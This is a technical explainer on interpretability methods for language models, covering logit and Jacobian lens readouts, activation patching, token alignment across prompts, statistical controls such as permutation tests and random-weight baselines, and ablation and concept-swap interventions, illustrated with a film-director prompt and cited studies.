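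A readout taken just before an answer also partly shows what the model is about to say. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked highly in the readout at the colon before the reply, and Claude answered "Soccer". Across 14 categories, the lens usually ranked possible answers in an order similar to the model's own, especially in later layers.

The last token can still show intermediate steps if the analyst looks at enough layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 ranked first at the last token, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

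Punctuation can be informative too. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. When they began its reply with a claim to have detected one, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the instructions. When they injected other words' lens vectors into the user's message, Claude reported the injected word in most trials. But they injected the vectors at every token of the message, so the test doesn't show that the comma itself mattered.

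Moving the readout position by one or two words probably matters least in the middle layers, where the same word stays at the top of Claude's readout from one position to the next much more often than it would by chance. This rarely happens in the early and final layers.

### Activation patching and the last token of a name

A lens shows what an activation resembles, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by replacing activations from one prompt with those from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which runs the model three times:

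1. Run the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the clean prompt.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation carries information that matters. A common score is

effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

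Here D is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If D is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means the patch fully restored the preference seen on the clean prompt.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, such as a person's name, and then restored activations one position at a time. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the subject's last token had a strong average effect across 1,000 factual statements. This is plausible because the last token is the first position at which the model has processed the whole subject.

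In one exception, "Madame de Montesson", the decisive token was "Madame". In another, the last token had only a weak effect and no other token of the name stood out. An analyst who always reads the last token of a name will therefore sometimes miss the information.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, another open model. Attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token, probably because the model was joining the pieces of the name there. This fits the later finding by Feucht and colleagues that models treat a multi-token word as a unit.

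The pattern also appears in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of always writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four of these models. In all four, the important activations were at the last subject token in the early to middle layers and at the answer position in the upper layers. Such models usually let each token attend to tokens on both sides, so reading order is probably not the whole explanation.

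In the film prompt, the subject is a description instead of a name. Its last token is "son", which is another reason to read that token, although these experiments mainly tested names.

### When prompts have different numbers of tokens

Suppose an analyst compares "The film Jaws was directed by" with "The film Finding Nemo was directed by". The tokeniser keeps "Jaws" whole but splits "Nemo" into "N" and "emo", even after a space. One title then takes up one token and the other takes up three, so every later word shifts by two positions:

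| Position | *Jaws* prompt | *Finding Nemo* prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | ␣film | ␣film |
| 3 | ␣Jaws | ␣Finding |
| 4 | ␣was | ␣N |
| 5 | ␣directed | emo |
| 6 | ␣by | ␣was |
| 7 | | ␣directed |
| 8 | | ␣by |

In the *Jaws* prompt, the token at position 6 is "by", where the lens should show "Steven". In the *Finding Nemo* prompt, it is the earlier word "was", where the lens might show "released". An analyst who reads position 6 in both prompts could wrongly conclude that the model encodes the director of *Jaws* but not the director of *Finding Nemo*. Averaging position 4 over the two prompts would mix a verb with the middle of a title.

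Patching by position number can be even more misleading. Copying position 5 from the *Jaws* prompt into the *Finding Nemo* prompt replaces the activation at "emo" with the one at "directed". The answer may well change, because "emo" is the first token at which the model has read the full title. The analyst could mistake this change for evidence that position 5 of the *Jaws* prompt identifies the film.

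Counting from the end solves part of the problem, because the last three tokens match and the fourth from the end is the last token of the title in both prompts. This works only if everything after the title is the same, so adding a year after one of the titles would break the alignment again.

### Ways to align prompts and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use names with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts this way. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues used single-token names to study indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

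Equal-length names make position numbers comparable, but single-token names are mostly common ones, so a result for "John" and "Mary" may not hold for rarer names. Prompts that align under one tokeniser may also fail under another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model has to complete with a later year. GPT-2 small splits years into two pairs of digits and completed every prompt correctly. Llama-3-8B splits them into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and it got none right. Its training data presumably never contained a year with a two-digit token followed by more digits, and it produced blank space instead.

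Another option is to align tokens by role. An analyst could label "Jaws" and "Finding Nemo" as the title and compare the two spans, whatever their lengths. Haklay and colleagues call such a set of labels a schema. In one of their examples, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject. Every prompt under a schema must have the same roles in the same order. Some of the indirect object sentences name Mary first and others name John first, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse the two groups separately. Putting both names in one span would have allowed a single analysis, but it would have mixed the giver with the recipient.

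Many researchers avoid the problem by reading only the final token, which has the same role in every prompt. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues did this with short family stories in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). In one story, Michael has a son called John, who has a sister named Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the correct next word is "daughter". The researchers applied the logit lens only at the final "'s" and excluded relations such as mother-in-law, which most of the models split into several tokens.

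Curth and colleagues also used patching to see what happened before the final token. They replaced one relationship word, such as "brother" with "father", and then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time. If restoring the changed word's position brings back the original answer, later layers can still use the information about that word there. If restoring the final token at a layer before the last brings back the answer, the information has already reached the final token by that layer. In longer stories, the models generally began moving this information at earlier layers, so a position and layer that suit a short prompt may be too late for a long one.

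This method needs a separate run for every combination of changed word, position and layer, so Curth and colleagues used at most 30 stories per setting. Reading only the final token takes much less compute, but it misses anything the model computes at earlier tokens and does not carry forward.

An analyst can also average over all the tokens of a name. Suppose the lens gives the right title logits of 1, 2 and 9 at the three tokens of "Finding Nemo", and a logit of 6 at "Jaws". The averages are 4 and 6, so "Jaws" looks stronger even though "Finding Nemo" has the highest single score. Taking each name's highest score avoids this but gives longer names more chances of an accidental hit. Averaging can also remove useful detail, as it did for the facts related to a name in Morand and colleagues' experiments.

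### How the corrupted prompt changes patching results

Even with perfect alignment, the result of a patching experiment depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the subject's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done, with swapping the subject for another of equal length.

On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of the MLP blocks was restored at the last subject token, a few neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, but the peak almost disappeared when the subject was replaced with another name. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than adding noise did.

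The apparent importance of the last subject token also depended on how they measured the output. The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the effect at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Probability of the answer | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token seems to matter far more than the middle ones when the test uses a replacement name and measures probability, but it seems to matter less with noise and the logit difference. It is still a sensible place to look, though how much it stands out depends partly on the method.

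The choice of token to corrupt also affects the results. In the sentence about John, Mary and the book, three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", patching found at most one of these heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", five of the six combinations of method and measure found all three. Changing the second "John" tests how the model detects which name appears twice, while changing the earlier names tests how it handles the names themselves.

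Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement names because models aren't trained on random noise. In normal sentences, the three copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name on average. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%), so the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when the tokens can't be aligned, so names of unusual length may get the less reliable test.

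### Circuits that distinguish positions

Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a small part of a model that is enough to perform a task. They score the connections, or edges, between components such as attention heads and keep the most important ones. Automatic methods usually add up each edge's scores over all positions, so any edge they keep is part of the circuit at every token.

Adding an edge's scores across tokens can hide its importance. Suppose one edge scores 100 at "clownfish" and −95 at "is", for a total of 5. An edge that scores 10 at both totals 20 and ranks higher. Many small scores can also outweigh one large score. An edge that scores 5 at all 14 tokens of the film prompt totals 70 and outranks one that scores 60 at "son" and 0 elsewhere.

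Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They ranked the edges by their summed scores and again with a method that prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data. In a similar test of the effect of many small scores, the corresponding differences were 17.5% and 3.6%.

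Their own method scores each edge separately at each position. For prompts of different lengths, it adds the scores within each labelled span and then averages over prompts. On the task about years, the position-aware circuits used far fewer edges than ordinary circuits, often by orders of magnitude, and matched the full model's behaviour about as well. They also needed fewer edges on the indirect object task and on a test of gender bias. This is good evidence that the model performs different computations at different positions, although all three tasks use fairly regular sentences.

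The labels also affected the results. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas. For the task about years, it first put all four digits of the starting year in one span, and small circuits built from this schema were less accurate. When the researchers told it which tokens most affected GPT-2's output, it split the year into two pairs of digits, as human experts had. A label that seems natural to a reader can therefore group tokens that the model treats differently. For the film titles, a single "title" span could hide the special role of the last token.

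### Chat templates and the first tokens

Developers train chat models to expect a template, a set of marker tokens that show where the user's message and the model's reply begin. If an analyst puts the film prompt inside a template, "is" ends the user's message and more tokens follow it. The model starts its answer after the last of these tokens, so "Andrew" may appear at that token instead of at "is".

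The start of the reply is a convenient place to take a readout because it has the same role in every conversation and the model has processed the whole question by then. But some words appear in the readout there regardless of the question. In models that other researchers had trained to behave badly, Gurnee and colleagues found "AI", "assistant", "bot" and "chat" at the start of replies to all kinds of prompts. A concept list for self-awareness that included "AI" could therefore register a match on every one of those prompts.

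Leaving out the template can also distort results. Curth and colleagues gave models plain stories so that the answer would be the next token. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy in intermediate layers but only 10% in the last layer, where the top token was often a row of underscores. They think the drop may be partly due to a mismatch in prompt format.

The first few positions need separate treatment because their activations are often unusually large, as in the replication on Qwen. Suppose the first of the film prompt's 14 activations has length 1,000 and the others have length 10. In an average over all 14, the first contributes a vector of length about 71 and the other 13 together contribute at most about 9, so the average would mostly reflect the activation at the first word, "The".

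The first token also has no earlier context in a model that reads from left to right, so its activation is the same in every prompt that begins with that token. A hit for "Nemo" there could therefore have nothing to do with clownfish. Some tokenisers add a marker at the start of the text, which moves all the tokens after it along by one position. If an analyst adds the marker to one prompt but not to the other, their tokens won't line up, even if the prompts have the same number of words.

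## Testing a concept list against controls

If "Nemo" ranks eighth on the film prompt, an analyst still needs to know how highly unrelated words rank on that prompt and how highly "Nemo" ranks on other prompts. Controls measure both directly, so the analyst doesn't have to assume, as the chance formula does, that an irrelevant readout orders the vocabulary randomly.

Most controls need more than one prompt. To test whether a model identifies films from their descriptions, an analyst could write 40 prompts like the one about the clownfish, each describing a different film and each with its own word list.

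### The order of the steps

The main safeguard is to make the choices before seeing the results:

1. Fix the word lists, their surface forms, the readout position, the layers and the score.
2. Build the control lists and control prompts.
3. Score the real lists and the controls in exactly the same way.
4. Report every combination of settings tried, including those that failed.

For the film prompts, the analyst might plan to track the most distinctive word of each title, with a leading space, read the last token of the description ("son" in the clownfish prompt), use layers from 40% to 90% of the model's depth, and record the best rank. The analyst can work out these details on practice prompts, as long as those prompts don't count towards the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistics in the field, exempts exploratory work from its recommendations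 because such work is meant to generate hypotheses.

Scoring the control lists in the same way as the real list means giving them the same search. If the real list is scored by its best rank across 20 layers, each control list must be too.

### Control words

A matched word has an unrelated meaning but otherwise resembles the listed word. For "Nemo", the analyst could look for unrelated names that are about as common, take up the same number of tokens and have the same number of single-token forms. If "Nemo" reaches the top ten at some layer, but so do 30 of 100 matched names, the hit is weak evidence.

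Frequency is hard to match if the developer hasn't published the training text, and the length and direction of a word's lens vector also affect its rank. Matching words by their average rank on unrelated text controls for all three. But "reef" would also rank above its matched words on the clownfish prompt, so this control can't distinguish the film from its subject matter.

The analyst can check whether the model has identified the film, and not just the kind of film, by scoring lists for other films with the same mix of title words and character names. If the list for *Finding Nemo* has one title word and two characters, the list for *Shrek* could be "Shrek", "Fiona" and "Donkey". The most useful comparisons are with similar films, such as other Pixar films and other films about the sea. If the scores for all their titles rise together, the readout may show only that the prompt is about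 a film, which is already explicit in the prompt.

*JLence*, an unreviewed replication of the Jacobian lens work on small open models, shows how testing another member of the same category can change a conclusion. Swapping the lens directions for France and China made the models answer questions about France as if they were about China. The control was to ask for Germany's capital after the same swap. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" stayed at about 0.5%, so the swap was fairly specific to France. In Gemma-2-9B, it rose to 72%, compared with 42% when the question was about France's capital. The swap in that model seems to have affected European countries in general.

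A stricter control uses words that the prompt itself suggests. "Clownfish" suggests "reef" and "anemone", and a search for a son suggests "missing" and "father". If these words rank as highly as "Nemo", then "Nemo" may rank highly only because it is also associated with the prompt. Even if they rank lower, "Nemo" could simply be the strongest association.

The test also needs a control for the answer, Andrew Stanton, because "Nemo" could rise through its connection with him. The analyst can track "Stanton" and another film he directed, such as *WALL-E*, at the same layers. If "Nemo" rises only when "Stanton" does, and *WALL-E* rises with them, the readout may reflect the director. If "Nemo" rises before "Stanton" and *WALL-E* stays low, leakage from the answer is less likely.

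### The same list on neutral prompts

The analyst can also keep the list and change the prompt. Neutral prompts have nothing to do with films but have similar grammar and the same ending, such as "The height of the tower in which a bell rings for the town is". The corrected score of word w on prompt x is

corrected(w, x) = s(w, x) − mean of s(w, n) over the neutral prompts n

Suppose s is minus the base-10 logarithm of the rank, so that first place scores 0 and 1,000th place scores −3. On the film prompt, "fish" ranks 5th (−0.7) and "Nemo" ranks 10th (−1). On the neutral prompts, "fish" averages −2 and "Nemo" averages −4. Subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 1.3 for "fish" and 3 for "Nemo", so "Nemo" is the more surprising hit even though it ranks lower on the film prompt.

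If the list has several words, the analyst should correct each word's score before picking the best one. Otherwise, a common word like "fish" could set the list's score on most prompts and hide a rise in the score for "Nemo".

This control removes the advantage of words that rank highly whatever the prompt. It can do the same for words that rank highly at one kind of position, such as "AI" at the start of a chatbot's reply, if the analyst reads the neutral prompts at that kind of position too. But because it subtracts the same amount from a word's score on every test prompt, it can't show whether the score for "Nemo" rises only for the film or for any mention of a clownfish.

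### Shuffling the lists

A permutation test shows whether the lists fit their own prompts better than they fit each other's. Suppose the analyst scores each of the 40 film prompts with its own list and gets an average corrected score of 1.8. The analyst then shuffles the 40 lists among the prompts at random, so that the clownfish prompt might get the list for *Jaws*, and calculates the average again. After 999 shuffles, the highest average is 0.9. The standard formula, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, is

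p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the true pairing) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Here p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 999) = 1/1000. The added 1 counts the true pairing as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. If 24 shuffles had matched or beaten the true pairing, p would be 25/1000, or 0.025. The test takes little compute because the analyst can reuse saved rankings without running the model again.

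Every shuffle uses the same words, prompts, layers and positions, so common words and a broad search can't produce a low p-value by themselves. The p-value of 1/1000 means that such a good fit would be rare if it didn't matter which list went with which prompt. It isn't the probability that the model failed to identify the films. A model would also pass if it merely associated words that go together in ordinary text, such as "Nemo" with "clownfish" or "Jaws" with "sharks".

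Shuffling only among similar films makes the test harder. For example, the analyst could shuffle the sea films among themselves and the films about toys among themselves. But small groups allow few arrangements. Three prompts can be arranged in only six ways, so p could not fall below about 1/6.

The lists also have to be written before anyone sees the readouts. Adding words to a list after seeing its prompt's readout raises the score of the true pairing but not the scores of most shuffled pairings, so enough such additions would give a tiny p-value for almost any readout.

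### Counterfactual prompts

An analyst can test whether a model identifies a film or only associates words with it by changing the prompt so that it no longer describes the film but keeps much of its wording. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) did this with 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

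Their entity recall score is a concept list with a single token, the first token of the intermediate's name. They read it with the logit lens at the last token of the description, here the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'":

entity recall = log of the logit lens probability of the name's first token

They then compared the original prompt's score with that of a changed prompt. In entity substitution, they replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller". In relation substitution, they kept the song but replaced "the singer of" with a phrase like "a plagiarist of". If the score had nothing to do with the description, the original prompt would score higher half the time. The score is for the same token in both prompts, so a common name has no advantage.

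For the second step, they nudged the activation in the direction that raises the entity recall score. They checked whether this moved the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A model with random weights passed this test about half the time, as expected. The table shows the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer in three sizes of LLaMA-2:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
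|---|---|---|---|
| First step, entity substitution | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, relation substitution | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the first step and weaker for the second, and only the evidence for the first improves with model size. In the 7B model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests with entity substitution and up to 38% with relation substitution. The baseline is 25%, the share that would pass both tests if each were an independent coin toss.

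That baseline is easy to beat. If 71% of prompts pass one test and 64% pass the other, and the two have nothing to do with each other, about 45% will pass both. The 46% result therefore gives little sign that prompts that passed one test were more likely to pass the other. (This is only a rough check, because the best layer differed between tests.)

Results also differ widely between types of prompt, which the averages don't show. With entity substitution, 12 of the 52 types exceeded 64% on both tests together in the 70B model. The paper's introduction describes this as reasoning in more than 80% of cases, but 80% is the threshold for each test separately, and the combined threshold is 64% (80% of 80%).

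Entity substitution can't rule out an association between the song title and the singer, because it removes the title. Relation substitution is a better test because it keeps the title. For the film prompt, the equivalent would be "The director of the aquarium in which a clownfish searches for his son is". If "Nemo" ranks lower on this prompt, the mention of a clownfish alone can't explain its rank on the original prompt. If it ranks just as highly, the result is ambiguous, because the model may still recognise the plot.

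Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a first token only approximates the whole name, but they also tested their score. In most middle and late layers, raising the score tended to make the model more likely to write the singer's name after a comma, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie". This supports the score as a measure of recall, but it also means that some of the score could reflect words the model might write next.

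### Prompts with a known shortcut

A concept list also needs negative cases, in which the model gives the right answer without using the intermediate concept. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to collect such cases by hiding parts of two-step questions from the model. If the model still answered correctly, they classed the question as a factual shortcut, meaning that the model could connect the remaining words directly to the answer. They also included questions that the model seemed to have memorised whole.

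A question counted as reasoning only if it had no such shortcut, the model could recall each fact separately, and the model included the intermediate when asked to write out its steps. Of 4,728 questions for LLaMA-2-7B, 1,878 had shortcuts and 328 met all three conditions.

They then applied the logit lens at the last token of the question's subject, such as "Machu Picchu", and took the top 1,000 tokens. Their measure, the attribute rate, is the share of these tokens that appear in Wikipedia passages about a given entity, after removing common words and fragments. The words from those passages are in effect a very long concept list compiled by a program.

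The attribute rate for the intermediate was 58% on reasoning questions and 5% on shortcut questions. The rates for the answer were closer, at 38% and 35%. When the researchers replaced the subject of the reasoning questions with another, the original intermediate's rate fell from 58% to 15%. A rule that predicts reasoning whenever the intermediate's rate exceeds the answer's was right for 88% of the reasoning questions and 90% of the shortcut questions.

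The gap between 58% and 5% is large, but the two sets contain different questions. Some of the gap could come from the subjects, if Wikipedia links some of them more closely to their intermediates. The paper also acknowledges that its evidence for the rule is indirect. A model with a shortcut available might still work out the intermediate, so a hit on a shortcut question isn't necessarily a false alarm.

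The paper's example of a shortcut is a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. *JLence* uses almost the same question as an example of two-step reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" between second and fourth place. But the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the model could have produced both words by association. An analyst could run the same list on "The height of the Eiffel Tower in metres is". If "Paris" and "France" still rank highly, their appearance on the original question is weak evidence of reasoning.

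The paper's reasoning example, which asks for the main language of the country where Machu Picchu is, needs the same check. "Peru" is among the top tokens at "Machu Picchu", but it might appear there whatever the question is.

For the film prompt, the analyst could remove the plot and leave only "director" and "clownfish". If the model still answers "Andrew Stanton", it may be using a shortcut, although it could also have inferred the film from those two words. Shortcut prompts are therefore most useful in large numbers. If a concept list scores as well on hundreds of them as on reasoning prompts, the analyst shouldn't use it to distinguish reasoning from shortcuts.

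### Control tasks and random weights

Another problem is that a classifier trained on activations may learn the task on its own. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose the real task is to label each word's part of speech. In the control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever it appears, so "film" might always be a 7 and "searches" always a 2. Because the labels are random, a classifier can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

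A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a classifier scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have memorised much of the real task too. A simpler classifier that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its accuracy is better evidence that the activations represent grammar.

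The logit and Jacobian lenses don't train on labels for each concept, so they don't need a control task. A classifier trained on lens scores may need one, although testing it on new topics, as Lee and Yoshinaga did, reduces the risk.

A more drastic control is to repeat the whole analysis on a model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about films. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods showed apparent responses in its brain because they didn't correct for the number of places tested.

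The paper shows that such a correction is not always enough. The researchers trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. At every layer, the classifiers for the trained model did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the classifiers for the random copies. Random layers still pass on information about which words are in the review, and a word like "terrible" helps a classifier recognise a negative one.

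For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model did better than the random copies. This means that much of the grammatical information in the other layers was already in the input.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which learn to break activations into simpler features. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found features that looked interpretable even in transformers with random weights.

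Randomising every weight gives too weak a control for a lens. The lens depends on the unembedding, so if that is random too, the rankings are arbitrary and "Nemo" will appear only at the uniform chance rate. A better control keeps the trained embeddings and unembedding, randomises the layers between them and fits a new Jacobian lens to the result. If "Nemo" still ranks highly, the hit doesn't depend on what the trained layers do. For example, the embedding of "clownfish" might already point partly towards "Nemo".

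*Dead Salmons* used a similar design to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and activations passed through random layers explained about 38%. By the end of the model, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

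An option that takes less compute is to multiply the activations at one layer by a random rotation matrix. This keeps their lengths and the angles between them but changes which tokens they point towards. The rotation also removes the advantage of tokens whose lens vectors lie along the average activation, so it can set the baseline too low. Neutral prompts keep that advantage and are usually the stricter test.

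### A table of all reasonable settings

Even an analyst who fixes the settings in advance could have made other sensible choices. In brain imaging, research groups have reached different results from the same data and question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers report how much their results change with their analytic choices.

For the 40 film prompts, the analyst could try four kinds of word list at two positions and with two ranges of layers, which makes 16 combinations. This table gives invented results for a hit in the top ten. Each number is the hit rate with the true lists minus the average hit rate after shuffling, in percentage points:

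| Word list | End of description, middle layers | End of description, all layers | Last token, middle layers | Last token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title words | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Character names | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Associated words | 6 | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| All words | 5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |

The median lead across the 16 results is 4 points, and only two results are above 6. Both use the associated words and include the early and late layers. One of them, measured at the end of the description over all layers, is 18 points, so an analyst who reported only that result would make the lead look much larger than it usually is. The 18-point lead may come from words like "fish" that echo the prompt, which the analyst can check by removing them.

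A permutation test on the best result alone would be misleading, because that result was chosen from 16. Suppose only six of 999 shuffles reach 18 points with those settings, which gives p = 7/1000. To correct for the choice, the analyst can calculate the whole table for each shuffle and keep its highest number. If 58 of the 999 shuffled tables contain a result of 18 or more, p is 59/1000, or about 0.06. This method also accounts for the dependence between the 16 results, since the same shuffle affects all of them.

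A real effect can also look fragile in such a table. The model may not carry information about the film's title to the last token, so the results there could be close to zero even if it identified every film. Someone could also make a true result look weaker, or a false one look stronger, by choosing which settings count as reasonable. The advance plan should therefore name one combination of settings as the main test. If a different combination looks promising, the analyst can test it on 40 new prompts.

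## Testing by intervention whether the listed concept matters

A concept list can pass every control in the previous section and still include a concept that has no effect on the model's answer. The controls can show that "Nemo" ranks highly because the prompt describes the film. To find out whether the model uses the concept of the film to name the director, an analyst has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

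### Words that are readable but unused

Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude on short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave it a Spanish passage with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" near the top of its word list in all four tasks.

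They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations at the question's tokens. Claude answered that the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and gave the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the answers about the language changed on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected.

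An analyst who listed "Spanish" would have found a match on every task, but swapping out the word's lens direction affected only half of them. Claude must have represented Spanish in some other form to continue the text. It may also have taken the language directly from the passage, since the swap covered only the question.

Models also retrieve facts before the prompt indicates which ones are needed. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "sport" comes after "Jordan", so at "Jordan" the model retrieves "basketball" along with other facts such as "Chicago". A lens could show both words, but only "basketball" matters for the answer. In the film prompt, "Pixar" might likewise be readable at "son" without helping the model find the director.

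### Ablation step by step

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along one direction. For an activation h and a word's lens vector v, the formula is

h_ablated = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) v

The analyst replaces the old vector with the new one and runs the remaining layers. If the output changes, something in the removed component mattered.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers. The lens vector for "Nemo" is (1, 0), the one for "Jaws" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation at "son" is (13, 4). Ignoring normalisation, the lens gives "Nemo" a score of 13 and "Jaws" a score of 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 4 = 11. Ablating "Nemo" leaves (0, 4), which lowers the score for "Nemo" to 0 but also lowers the score for "Jaws" to 3.2, because the two vectors overlap. If the model then becomes less likely to answer "Andrew", the answer may have depended on "Nemo" or on something that all film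 titles share.

An ablation can also leave much of a concept behind. Nanda expects lens vectors to match the model's own directions only roughly, so removing one may remove only a fraction of the concept. He, Blank and Bhatia found that ablating the Chinese phrase tokens that Qwen's lens shows on puns had little effect, but steering the model away from the same tokens changed its responses. Steering subtracts a chosen amount of the vector, so it can push the activation past zero, but it also magnifies any error in the vector. An unchanged answer after an ablation is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

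### The lens-coordinate swap step by step

The exchange of "Spanish" for "French" was a lens-coordinate swap, which puts a second concept in place of the one it removes. It has four steps:

1. Put the lens vectors of the original word and its replacement side by side in a matrix, V = [v_s v_t].
2. Find the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation. These are its lens coordinates, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
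3. Exchange the two coordinates, which gives σ(c).
4. Add the resulting change to the activation:

h_swapped = h + V(σ(c) − c)

In the toy model, (13, 4) equals 10 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so the coordinates are 10 for "Nemo" and 5 for "Jaws". Swapping them gives 5 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8). The lens now scores "Nemo" at 11 and "Jaws" at 13, the reverse of their original scores. If the activation had a third number and both lens vectors had a zero in that position, the swap would leave that number unchanged.

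Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

h_swapped = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

In the example, the change is 5 × (−0.4, 0.8) = (−2, 4). The swap always moves the activation along the difference between the two lens vectors, and the distance depends on how much stronger the original concept is than its replacement. If neither concept is present, the swap leaves the activation almost unchanged.

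The main advantage of a swap over ablation is that the analyst can predict a particular new answer. Replacing "Nemo" with "Jaws" in the film prompt should change "Andrew" to "Steven", for Steven Spielberg. General damage to the activation could easily make "Andrew" less likely, but it would rarely make "Steven" the top answer. The analyst should still try the same swap on an unrelated question, because in one of the models tested in *JLence*, swapping France for China also changed the answer about Germany.

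### Results on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues used ablation to compare the three lenses. For each prompt, they removed the direction that a lens assigns to the known intermediate and measured how much Claude's output changed, using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q), summed over all tokens

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its new one. If the probability of the answer falls from 90% to 50% and one other token has the rest, the KL divergence is about 0.37. On two-step facts, ablating the Jacobian lens's directions caused roughly twice as much divergence as ablating those of the logit lens or the tuned lens. This suggests the Jacobian lens comes closest of the three to the directions Claude uses, although KL divergence counts any change in the output, including a change to nonsense.

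Swaps provide better evidence. In 50 two-step prompts, the researchers replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category, such as one animal with another, at every token position. A swap succeeded if the model's top choice became the answer that fitted the new concept. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 56% to 81%, so the difference between the models is uncertain. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

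Even 54% is far above what random disruption would produce, so many of the intermediates clearly affected the answer, but the failures are harder to interpret. In a related test, the prompt named the concept directly, as in "the capital of France is", and the researchers applied the same swap whatever the question was. The swap succeeded on 76 of 192 combinations of concepts and questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, and on 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked on 42 of 48 trials with countries and on none of the 48 with numbers.

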